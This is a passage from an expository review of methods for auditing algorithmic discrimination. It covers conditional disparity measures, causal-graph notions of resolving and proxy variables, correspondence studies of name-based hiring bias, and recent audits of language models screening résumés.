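Wachter and colleagues propose a related measure for discrimination cases in the European Union. The European Court of Justice has said that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy a disputed rule with the same proportions for women. In practice, courts have often looked only at the people a rule disadvantages and asked whether most of them belong to the protected group.

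That shortcut does little harm when the protected group is half the population, as in the early sex discrimination cases, but it can miss discrimination against minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 black employees and a rule that disadvantages all 10 black employees. The rule would pass the majority test once it also disadvantaged 10 white employees.

Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, uses two shares among people who have the same attributes *R*:

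*A*(*R*) = the protected group's share of the people who get the good outcome

*D*(*R*) = the protected group's share of the people who do not

There is a disparity if *D*(*R*) is greater than *A*(*R*). Wachter and colleagues prove in an appendix that if the shares are equal, both groups have the same chance of the good outcome. In the six Berkeley departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. The majority test would have missed this clear disparity because women made up less than half of those rejected. After weighting each department by its number of applicants, Wachter and colleagues found that women were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted. Their table misprints one count, but correcting it changes each of these two figures by less than a percentage point.

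Conditional disparity and the unexplained part can make the same predictions look different. The second football example has 1,000 people in each name group, and a prediction of "footballer" counts as the good outcome. Group 2 makes up 66% of the people without the prediction and 26% of those with it, a difference of 40 points. Accounting for football reduces the difference to 11 points, so about a quarter of it remains. By the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues, the unexplained part is only about a tenth of the gap. Both results are valid, but a court should know which measure was used.

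Wachter and colleagues want courts to be told the size of the disparity rather than given a pass or fail result, because with data on millions of people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. They leave courts to decide how much disparity is too much and which attributes are reasonable to account for, and they object to developers settling these questions by default.

The measure also requires data on the protected attribute. An auditor who does not have this data may infer the attribute from other information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) compares price gaps measured with customers' reported race to those measured with race estimated partly from their names. Controlling for demographic composition and neighbourhood reduced the gaps measured with reported race. With estimated race, the same controls left too large a gap for Black customers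 and shrank the gap for Asian customers too much. The problem would be worse in Wikidata5m, which has no gender relation, because an auditor who inferred gender from given names could not separate the influence of gender from that of the name.

### Too few people to compare

Accounting for one attribute is seldom enough, since two footballers can differ in position, country and much else. But each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. For example, a name might have ten bearers, the minimum in the 2021 audit, six of whom have a football relation. Dividing those six by playing position leaves one or two people in each group, and dividing them again by country leaves most groups empty.

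Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that if every person has a unique combination of attributes, an auditor finds no discrimination because there is nobody to compare anyone with. A company could therefore make its system look fair by adding attributes.

To address this, the researchers put broadly similar people into the same group. They tried it on Adult, a standard dataset of American incomes, with between 5 and 16 groups. They left out gender and income when forming the groups. They also left out marital status, occupation and family relationship, which are closely tied to gender, to prevent it from shaping the groups indirectly. Grouping people by broad similarity made the groups large enough to compare, but the researchers had to decide which attributes make two people similar.

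Testing many small cells can also produce false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 cells of a fair system at the usual 5% level should expect about five to look biased. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend combining the cells into one summary, unless there was good reason to suspect bias affecting a particular group before anyone looked at the data.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents a significance test that adapts to the size of each subgroup, and Condor, a method that measures how much a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after accounting for features relevant to the task, even where the relationships are not linear. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) warns that finding no dependence does not establish that there is none if the test rarely detects dependence.

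### Which attribute to account for

One attribute can explain all of a gap while another explains none of it. In the football example, football explains the whole 0.34 gap. If half of each name group had been born in Nottingham, birthplace would explain none of it, because an attribute can explain a gap only when the groups have different shares of its values.

Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult dataset, where they measured the gap between men and women in the chance of a high income. They treated each of 12 other attributes in turn as the explanation for the gap. Race explained almost none of it, since the racial makeup of men and women was nearly the same. Age and weekly working hours explained some of it. Family relationship explained much of it, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely restates gender. An auditor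 who chose the attribute that explained the most would have chosen one of the worst justifications in the dataset. Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that no objective truth determines which attribute is the more reasonable explanation, and that the law or domain experts have to choose.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe two errors an auditor can make in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. An auditor who leaves out a relevant attribute can mistake a legitimate difference for discrimination, and one who includes an irrelevant attribute can hide discrimination that the audit should have reported. They propose estimating how well each case serves the decision-maker's goal, controlling for that estimate alone, and then checking how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. Attributes unrelated to the goal then drop out without anyone having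 to judge them one by one. The approach needs a goal that the decision-maker can measure, such as a correct profession in fact completion. But an employer's goal is good work from people it has not yet hired, and it will never observe the work of those it rejects.

Even a well-chosen attribute can carry bias into the predictions. Suppose the fictitious university trains a classifier on its past decisions after deleting the gender column. The classifier can learn to admit 17% of applicants for medicine and 43% for computer science, whatever their gender. A comparison within each programme would show no difference between men and women. But Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that fair decisions would have led to rates of 20% and 40%, so the classifier has turned part of the old bias against women into a penalty for choosing medicine. They therefore require a classifier to match the fair rate for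 each programme as well as to treat men and women in it alike.

The football example shows why the choice of attribute needs an outside justification. Every number would stay the same if the attribute were "has an unbroken employment record" instead of "has a football relation", the prediction were "invited to interview" instead of "predicted footballer", and most people in group 1 were men and most in group 2 were women. The employment record would then explain the whole gap of 0.34. But filtering applicants by continuous employment can penalise carers, and many people would object to it. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) argues more generally that mathematics cannot justify the analyst's choice of what to condition on, and warns that the chosen attributes may themselves reflect past unfairness.

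One safeguard is to choose which attributes to account for before anyone sees the results. In the audit procedure in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which concerns decisions about people in different places, a regulator first declares how much geographical variation is legitimate. If the regulator allows too little, harmless clustering looks like discrimination, and if it allows too much, the audit accepts a real disparity as legitimate. Declaring the standard in advance prevents a company from trying one attribute after another until the gap disappears, but the declared standard can still be wrong. According to the paper, whether a regional pattern is legitimate is a normative judgement, because fair and unfair patterns can look identical in the data.

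*Evidence for Police Discrimination* goes further and argues that comparisons of rates are not evidence for or against discrimination without additional assumptions, because accounting for one more variable can always change the result. In Berkeley's department A, for example, either favouritism towards women or a stronger set of women applicants would produce the 20-point gap, and we cannot tell which from the admission rates alone. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) therefore re-examined the case in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, using statistical tests of causal hypotheses.

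## Using a causal graph to mark acceptable and unacceptable routes

A causal hypothesis specifies which attributes influence which others. One hypothesis about Berkeley admissions is that gender influenced which department people applied to, and that the department influenced their chance of admission. A rival hypothesis adds that admissions staff also reacted to gender itself. Most people would object more to the second. An auditor who draws both as graphs can mark the direct route from gender to admission as the objectionable one.

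### Graphs, paths and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and the arrows never form a loop. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards, such as gender → department → admission. In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) draw a graph of university admissions with paths from race to the decision through qualifications, hobbies and address. An auditor might accept the path through qualifications and object to the one through address.

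An arrow is a claim about what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. Researchers call such a change an intervention, and write do(*P* = *p*) for setting the variable *P* to the value *p*. An intervention on *P* deletes every arrow that points into *P*, because the usual causes of *P* no longer determine its value. A correlation between observed values doesn't by itself show what an intervention would do. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel prizes per head, but Ganguly and colleagues point out that eating more chocolate would not lead to more prizes. Something else, such as prosperity, probably influences both.

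A simple comparison of overall rates can hide a bias completely. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical system for deciding which teachers to fire. Half the schools are in rich areas and half in poor ones. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with low marks and 5.8% of those whose classes started with high marks, so the comparison shows no bias. But in rich areas it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and only about 7% of those with high-scoring ones. The overall rates hide this because few teachers in rich areas have low-scoring classes.

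If someone gave every teacher a weak class, regardless of area, the system would fire 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13% of them. If someone gave them all a strong class, it would fire about 4.4%. Both results rely on the graph's assumption that area is the only common cause of class level and firing.

### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes labels for variables that lie on a path from a protected attribute to a prediction. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory, and the paper's example is the choice of department at Berkeley. The protected attribute also influences a proxy, but the auditor thinks a proxy should not affect the prediction. In practice, a proxy is an observable feature that correlates strongly with the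 protected attribute. The paper's examples include names, visual features and languages spoken at home.

In these terms, the practitioner in the 2021 audit would label sport and playing position as resolving variables and given name as a proxy. The labels lead to three definitions:

- A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.
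- It exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if some directed path from the protected attribute reaches it through a proxy.
- It exhibits *no proxy discrimination* if intervening on the proxy never changes the distribution of predictions, so that P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′, where *R* is the prediction.

The second definition includes the word "potential" because a proxy can influence a prediction along several paths whose effects cancel out. In that case the proxy has no overall effect, and the third definition holds.

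If the auditor accepts no resolving variables, then under the first definition gender may not influence the prediction at all, which is a causal version of demographic parity. The auditor could also accept only the person's true profession as a resolving variable, so that gender could affect the prediction only through that profession. This standard suits fact completion better than hiring, where there is no true profession yet.

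### Two default attitudes

An auditor will rarely label every variable in the graph, so Kilbertus and colleagues describe two default views of the paths from a protected attribute. The skeptical view treats every path as unacceptable unless a resolving variable justifies it, while the benevolent view treats every path as acceptable unless it runs through a proxy.

Suppose gender influences a person's given name, sport and school, and all three influence the predicted profession. School is in the graph because some schools admit only girls or only boys. The auditor has labelled sport as resolving and given name as a proxy, but has not labelled school.

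| Path from gender to predicted profession | Skeptic | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|
| Through sport (resolving) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Through given name (proxy) | Rejected | Rejected |
| Through school (no label) | Rejected | Allowed |
| Direct, with nothing in between | Rejected | Allowed |

The two attitudes agree about sport and given name but disagree about school. A skeptic expects anyone who wants to use school to justify it, while someone who takes the benevolent view expects anyone who objects to explain why. An audit that covers many relations will leave most of them unlabeled, so most of its results will depend on the default attitude.

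Allowing the direct path seems like a mistake, since few people would want a system to adjust its prediction based on someone's gender. An auditor can rule this out by treating the recorded gender as a proxy, which fits the distinction Kilbertus and colleagues make between gender itself and the observable signs of it that a program receives.

The attitudes can also conflict when every variable has a label. Suppose employers have favoured some names, so that a name influences how much work experience a person has. The path is now gender → given name → experience → prediction. If experience is a resolving variable, this path is acceptable under the skeptical view but unacceptable under the benevolent view because it passes through a name.

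### Two graphs that produce the same data

Kilbertus and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that even when an auditor has specified the resolving variables, no criterion that uses only observed data can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Collecting more data does not remove this limit. It applies to demographic parity distance and to the conditional comparisons in the Berkeley case. The theorem also covers the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds, a rule that requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome.

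The proof needs only two graphs that produce identical data but deserve different verdicts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) provides both graphs and illustrates them with examples such as lending. Let *A* be a protected attribute that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *Y* be 1 if a person repays a loan and −1 otherwise. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability.

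In the first graph, *A* influences income, *X*₁, which alone determines the chance of repayment:

- *X*₁ is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is *A* + 1 with probability σ(2*A*), and *A* − 1 otherwise.
- *Y* = 1 with probability σ(2*X*₁).
- *X*₂ = *X*₁ − *A*.

The best predictor of repayment is *X*₁. In the second graph, *A* influences repayment directly, and repayment influences *X*₂, which could be a record of financial activity:

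- *Y* = 1 with probability σ(2*A*).
- *X*₂ is normally distributed with mean *Y* and variance 1.
- *X*₁ = *A* + *X*₂.

Here the best predictor is *A* + *X*₂.

The two graphs produce the same data, so every average, correlation and conditional rate is identical. In the second graph, *X*₁ equals *A* plus *Y* plus noise, so its mean is *A* + 1 with probability σ(2*A*) and *A* − 1 otherwise, as in the first graph. For someone whose *A* and *X*₂ are known, the log odds of repayment are 2*A* + 2*X*₂ = 2*X*₁, so the probability of repayment is σ(2*X*₁), again as in the first graph.

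If *X*₁ is labelled as resolving, the first graph has no unresolved discrimination, because *A* reaches the best predictor only through *X*₁. In the second graph, the predictor adds *A* itself to the financial record, so *A* reaches it without passing through *X*₁, which is unresolved discrimination. Hardt and colleagues compare this to profiling. Someone who inspected the program might notice that it uses *A*, but nobody could find this out from the data.

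The theorem still allows some learning about causes from data, because the example depends on an exact coincidence. The arrows in the first graph would normally make *A* and *X*₂ related among people with the same *Y*, but with these particular formulas the relationship vanishes. Researchers often assume faithfulness, meaning that such coincidences do not occur, and can then use data to rule out some graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact cancellation should be expected in predictors, because engineers may build it in on purpose.

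### Removing the influence of a name

The simplest example of deliberate cancellation has a protected attribute *A*, a proxy *P* such as a given name, and one other feature *X*, such as work experience. In a linear model,

*X* = *aA* + *bP* + noise

*R* = *cP* + *dX*

where *R* is the prediction. The engineer chooses *c* and *d*, but *a* and *b* describe how the world works. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

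*R* = (*c* + *db*)*P* + *d*(*aA* + noise)

Intervening on the name changes only the first term, so the name's total influence is *c* + *db*. Removing that influence requires *c* = −*db*. With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, *c* must be −1.

For example, let *P* be 1 for names that employers have favoured and 0 for other names. Two people are alike in every other way, with *aA* + noise equal to 3 for both:

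| | *P* = 0 | *P* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, *X* | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Prediction without the name (*c* = 0) | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction with *c* = −1 | 6 | 6 |

Dropping the name from the inputs leaves the second person a point ahead, because the name has already increased that person's experience. To remove the advantage, the program has to take the name as an input and subtract its effect. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that dropping a proxy is enough if no directed path leads from it to any feature the predictor uses.

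Embeddings trained on the whole knowledge graph do not meet that condition, because they reflect each person's given name. Retraining them without the name triples would remove this path but not gender's influence through sport or school, which is acceptable under the benevolent view.

The correction also requires the causal effect *b*, which the engineer cannot get just by comparing people with different names. Suppose *A* is 0 or 1, *a* = 1, and *A* = 1 for 90% of the people with favoured names but only 10% of the others. Average experience differs between the name groups by 0.5 + 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.3. An engineer who mistook 1.3 for *b* would set *c* = −2.6. The favoured name would then lower the prediction by 1.6 points, a bigger distortion than the one-point advantage the correction was meant to remove. In this model, comparing people with the same *A* would give the correct 0.5. If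 *A* is gender, Wikidata5m lacks the data for that comparison.

Satisfying the skeptic is harder still. Suppose gender influences experience both directly and through a resolving variable such as education, and the engineer wants to cancel only the direct influence. Kilbertus and colleagues show that in the linear case this is possible if the predictor takes gender as an input, with weight −*da*. Otherwise the engineer has to drop experience altogether, which also removes the part that education had justified.

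### Judging whole paths

Labelling variables is a shortcut for judging each path separately. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging each path would be a fuller treatment, but they consider it tedious in practice. This fuller approach is called path-specific fairness. The auditor imagines changing the protected attribute along the objectionable paths only, leaving its influence along all other paths unchanged.

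Makhlouf and colleagues work through an invented example with 12 job applicants. Gender affects the hiring decision directly, through hobbies, which they treat as a proxy, and through education, which they accept as an explanation. The effect along the objectionable paths is

P(hired, if female directly and for hobby but male for education) − P(hired, if male throughout)

In the example this is 8/12 − 9/12 = −1/12, so being female lowers an applicant's probability of getting a job by 1/12 for reasons the auditor rejects. The calculation uses the hobby and education each applicant would have had as the other gender. Makhlouf and colleagues could make these values up, but an auditor has to estimate them from data and a graph.

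In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied the idea to AI systems that score résumés. They generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, and tested four language models and four models that also read images. They treated effects through education and work experience as acceptable, and effects through name and address as unacceptable. These two groups of attributes may influence each other, so the result can depend on which group the calculation changes first. Yu and colleagues therefore averaged the results from both orders. They identified five patterns of discrimination that overall measures missed. For instance, a preference for some names can offset a difference in qualifications, leaving the total effect near zero.

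Yu and colleagues avoided some uncertainty about the graph by creating their own data. They assumed that first names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race. This is true of their résumés because they constructed them that way, but real names also vary with class and religion. They describe their division of attributes as one plausible choice among several.

The accepted attributes form a business necessity set, a term from American employment law. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use it for variables that a decision-maker may justifiably use even if this creates a difference between groups. Any difference that arises in other ways counts as discriminatory. Instead of drawing every arrow, they sort variables into the protected attribute, its possible consequences, background factors it does not influence, and the outcome. In *Reconciling Predictive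 and Statistical Parity* (2023), they argue that the choice of set also reconciles these two standards, which seem incompatible. With a small set, predictions must be nearly independent of the protected attribute, and as the set grows, they must reproduce more of the differences that exist in reality.

An auditor who accepts a path still has to decide how strong its influence may be. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. A program learns these rates accurately and then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. It hires all the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. *Weak* business necessity allows the scores to reflect the original difference but does not allow the cut-off to add to it, while *strong* business necessity allows both. A classifier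 that reports only each person's most likely profession can magnify small differences in the same way, even if the auditor has accepted the path through sport.

Newer work extends these sets to harder cases. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapt the method to protected attributes that vary continuously, as age does. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, consider a language model that invents several facts about a person at once. In their example, it writes a story about a 40-year-old woman and has to supply her education, employment and salary. If the analyst accepts only education as a reason for differences in salary, two paths remain open:

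- sex → education → salary
- sex → education → employment → salary

The method removes the direct effect of sex on salary, and the effect through employment that bypasses education.

Okanović and colleagues also give a condition under which an analyst can calculate the permitted effects. If a variable is in the accepted set, every direct cause of it that the protected attribute influences must be too. Accepting playing position would therefore mean accepting sport, which seems harmless. But if names influence work experience, accepting experience would also mean accepting names, which the auditor may not be able to defend. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an analyst who rejects names may still be able to do the calculation with stronger assumptions.

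### Disputes about the graph and the labels

All of these methods can fail if the graph is wrong, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available. Software cannot reliably supply one either. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies several procedures for discovering causal graphs to the Adult income dataset, and paths that matter for fairness appear, disappear or remain unresolved depending on the procedure.

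Omitting a variable from a causal graph can be as damaging as drawing an arrow wrongly. Suppose family wealth influences both which sport people take up and which profession they enter. Men and women who play the same sport may then differ in wealth, and an analysis that omits wealth would attribute the resulting difference in professions to gender. The assumption that no such hidden cause exists is widely regarded as strong, according to *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which applies path analysis to credit decisions. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, partially addresses the problem with a way to calculate how unfair a predictor could become if hidden causes of a given strength existed.

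Another objection is that it is unclear what it means to intervene on gender or race. Kilbertus gives the example of an employer who rejects a pregnant applicant. If we ask what would have happened had she been a man, we could imagine that she was male from birth or that the recruiter took her for a man, and in either case it is unclear what happens to the pregnancy. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) likewise describes the idea that race causes worse treatment as widely used but hard to state precisely.

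The influence of a given name is easier to test than the influence of gender, because a researcher can change the name on an application and leave everything else the same. However, this test measures only how recruiters react to the name, not any discrimination that had already affected the applicant's education or experience.

Even with a correct graph, people have to choose the labels. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, point out that physical strength might be a resolving variable for an employer hiring for a physical job, but not for a college recruiting students for an athletics programme. Kilbertus and colleagues list languages spoken at home as a proxy, yet Kilbertus also says that an employer may fairly require language skills that depend on an applicant's country of origin. Kilbertus also warns in the thesis that some departments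 at Berkeley, the standard example, may have been hostile to women, in which case treating the choice of department as a resolving variable would excuse the hostility.

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that their method depends on assumptions and argue that people should debate those assumptions instead of searching for one correct statistical measure. *Fair Enough?* (2023) similarly recommends discussing each variable's role before choosing a measure. *Causal Humility* proposes "Causal Cards", documents that record the assumptions and omissions behind a fairness claim so that others can contest them.

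Stating the assumptions in a causal graph is a good reply to the complaint that the labels are subjective, because an auditor who keeps sport and removes given name makes the same choices without a graph. With a graph, a critic can dispute a particular arrow or label, for example with evidence that a club turned women away from a sport. Stating the assumptions is a weaker reply to the complaint that the graph may be wrong, because it helps only if someone knows enough to challenge them. The precise numbers these methods produce may also discourage people from trying.

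## What a given name carries, and how its effect is tested

Keidar and colleagues suggested removing given name because it "should normally not affect" a person's occupation. This could be a causal claim, that names don't lead people into particular jobs, or a norm, that employers and programs should ignore names. Few people would dispute the norm. The causal claim holds up fairly well for which careers people choose, but not for whom employers choose. When researchers sent employers equivalent applications under different names, the name changed the applicants' chances.

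### Why names predict professions

Parents usually name a child years before the child has an occupation. Their choice depends on the child's sex, the fashion of the time, and their own language, religion, ethnic background and social class. Jennifer was the most popular name for American girls from 1970 to 1984, so an American Jennifer is probably a woman in her forties or fifties. Mohammed suggests a Muslim family and Siobhán an Irish one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that names also convey education, income and citizenship.

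All of these characteristics are associated with profession, so names are too. If the name itself has no influence, then

P(profession | name) = sum over all groups *g* of P(profession | *g*) × P(*g* | name)

where *g* is a combination of characteristics such as sex, birth decade and country. Here is a simple case with invented figures. Suppose 30% of the men in a graph are footballers and 5% of the women. If 98% of the people with a certain name are women, the share of footballers among them will be 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%. For a name whose bearers are 98% men, it will be 29.5%. The two names differ by 24 points without having influenced anyone, and the difference disappears once an auditor compares men with men and women with women.

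Birth decade probably matters more in Wikidata than in the general population, because footballers become notable in their twenties and politicians often decades later. A name fashionable in the 1990s should therefore be more common among Wikidata's footballers than among its politicians. The name's score in the 2021 audit is thus compatible with names having no influence on careers.

### Whether names steer careers

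In *Why Susie Sells Seashells by the Seashore*, published in 2002, Brett Pelham, Matthew Mirenberg and John Jones argued that people gravitate towards places and jobs whose names resemble their own. They attributed this to "implicit egotism", meaning that people tend to like themselves and so like things that remind them of themselves. In the 1990 census, the names Dennis, Jerry and Walter each belonged to about 0.4% of American men, but a national search for dentists found 482 Dennises, 270 Jerrys and 257 Walters.

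In *Spurious?* (2011), Uri Simonsohn reproduced these patterns but attributed them mostly to birth cohort, geography and ethnicity, and in some cases to reverse causality. Walter had gone out of fashion earlier than Dennis, so more of the Walters had retired. If that was the reason, Dennises should also outnumber Walters in professions that don't sound like Dennis, and Simonsohn found that they did among lawyers.

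Pelham and Mauricio Carvallo replied in 2015 with census records that let them account for sex, ethnicity and education. Men worked more often than expected in 11 occupations that matched their surnames, such as baker, carpenter and farmer. This evidence is better, but sons can inherit a trade along with a surname, and a study of surnames provides little evidence about given names. In 2023, Promothesh Chatterjee, Himanshu Mishra and Arul Mishra tested first names with word embeddings, which are learned from large collections of text. After adding controls, they found that names were associated with professions that start with the same letter. However, word embeddings reflect associations in the text whatever their source, so this result depends on how well the controls captured cohort and ethnicity.

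This disagreement hardly matters for an audit. Even if the name caused the entire surplus of dentists called Dennis, that would be a little over 200 dentists among roughly half a million American men with the name. An effect that small could not produce the name's score in the 2021 audit.

### Names that follow from a job

Some people take a new name because of their profession. Robert Prevost became Leo XIV when the cardinals elected him pope in 2025, and Anjezë Bojaxhiu took the name Teresa when she became a nun. Sumo wrestlers compete under ring names, and Reginald Dwight performs as Elton John. In a causal graph, the arrow for these people runs from profession to name, so naming a child Leo would not make him more likely to become pope. But the name is still good evidence of the profession, and removing it from a system that completes facts about popes would not make the system fairer.

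Wikidata has separate fields for birth names and pseudonyms, so how much such cases affect the "given name" relation depends on how editors fill them in. The cases are also too rare to make up much of the relation's score. Keidar and colleagues' word "normally" allows for them.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that 19% of job applicants have changed their names, mainly because they were worried about discrimination. If that figure is roughly right, the names on applications are partly a response to how employers treat names.

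### Sending employers identical applications

In a correspondence study, researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious applications and assign the names at random, so any systematic difference in employers' replies must come from the name.

The best-known study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered about 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 résumés, each with a distinctively White or distinctively African American name. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African American name about 15. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A better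 résumé also helped applicants with White names more, so African American applicants could not easily close the gap by improving their qualifications.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. At each company they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the average contact rate for Black applicants.

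Repeated applications to each company also showed that the effect varied widely among them. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the evidence was strong enough to identify 23 companies as discriminating. For sex, the average gap was close to zero, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

A common objection is that names signal class as well as race, so employers may be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rates of individual names with the education of the mothers who typically chose them, and found little evidence that class explained the gap. The check was not very sensitive because it used only nine names for each combination of race and sex. The evidence that names convey education and income suggests that the objection is partly right.

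Whether employers react to the race or the social class that a name suggests matters for measuring racial discrimination precisely, but much less for deciding what to do about given names. A correspondence study measures the effect of the whole name, including everything an employer infers from it. If employers turned down an applicant named Lakisha because they assumed her parents were poor, she would still have lost an interview because of her name, for a reason unrelated to the job.

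### Swapping names in front of language models

Researchers now run the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which some employers use to screen applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. These are some of the results, where a positive gap favours White names:

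| Model | Released | Gap in callback rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the audit, was the only one that significantly favoured White names. It was also the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the gap among human employers, but the human figure they use, 1.6 points, is adjusted for employer and occupation. The model's gap is almost the same as Kline and colleagues' headline figure of 2.1 points.

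Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes two. In a 2025 audit of more than 360,000 résumés, models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. In a 2024 audit, programs that match résumés to job descriptions favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

Keita and colleagues found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. They took 2,484 résumés, made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male version.

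Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The gap in callbacks for Black applicants was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. In the rankings, being first on the list had an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

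### Why the audits disagree

One likely reason is that companies have changed their post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from ordinary text is trained further on selected examples and human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage and found that it made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. The study stated each candidate's sex and race outright, so it did not test how models interpret names. Still, its results fit the reversal that Gao and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024.

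Training cannot be the whole explanation. No model released after 2023 significantly favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit, yet GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, gave men higher salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' study. The type of question probably matters too. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. An auditor's conclusion about which gender the models favour would therefore depend on whether the audit asked about hiring or pay.

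The amount of context also matters. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first reproduced earlier results in which a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps remained after they removed the language about diversity from the company description, which could have caused them.

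Some studies also change more than the name. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns and descriptions too, calling men "decisive", for example, and women "empathetic". In a smaller test with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The name, title and pronouns together raised men's salary estimates in three models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

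Vohra and Ravikiran tested another explanation, that models favour minorities when they rate applicants one at a time but penalise them when they rank applicants side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid had found this reversal, but it did not appear in hiring. They also found that models easily recognise a typical audit. When models ranked identical applications under different names, they ranked them as tied every time, so this comparison could not reveal a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

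Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't fully agree with those of Gao and colleagues either. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error rules out an average effect that large across their five models, but not for Qwen alone. The two audits may have covered different situations, since Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic applications in each field, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings. The best way to find out would be to give the same models the same applications and vary the question, the context and the cues to identity one at a time.

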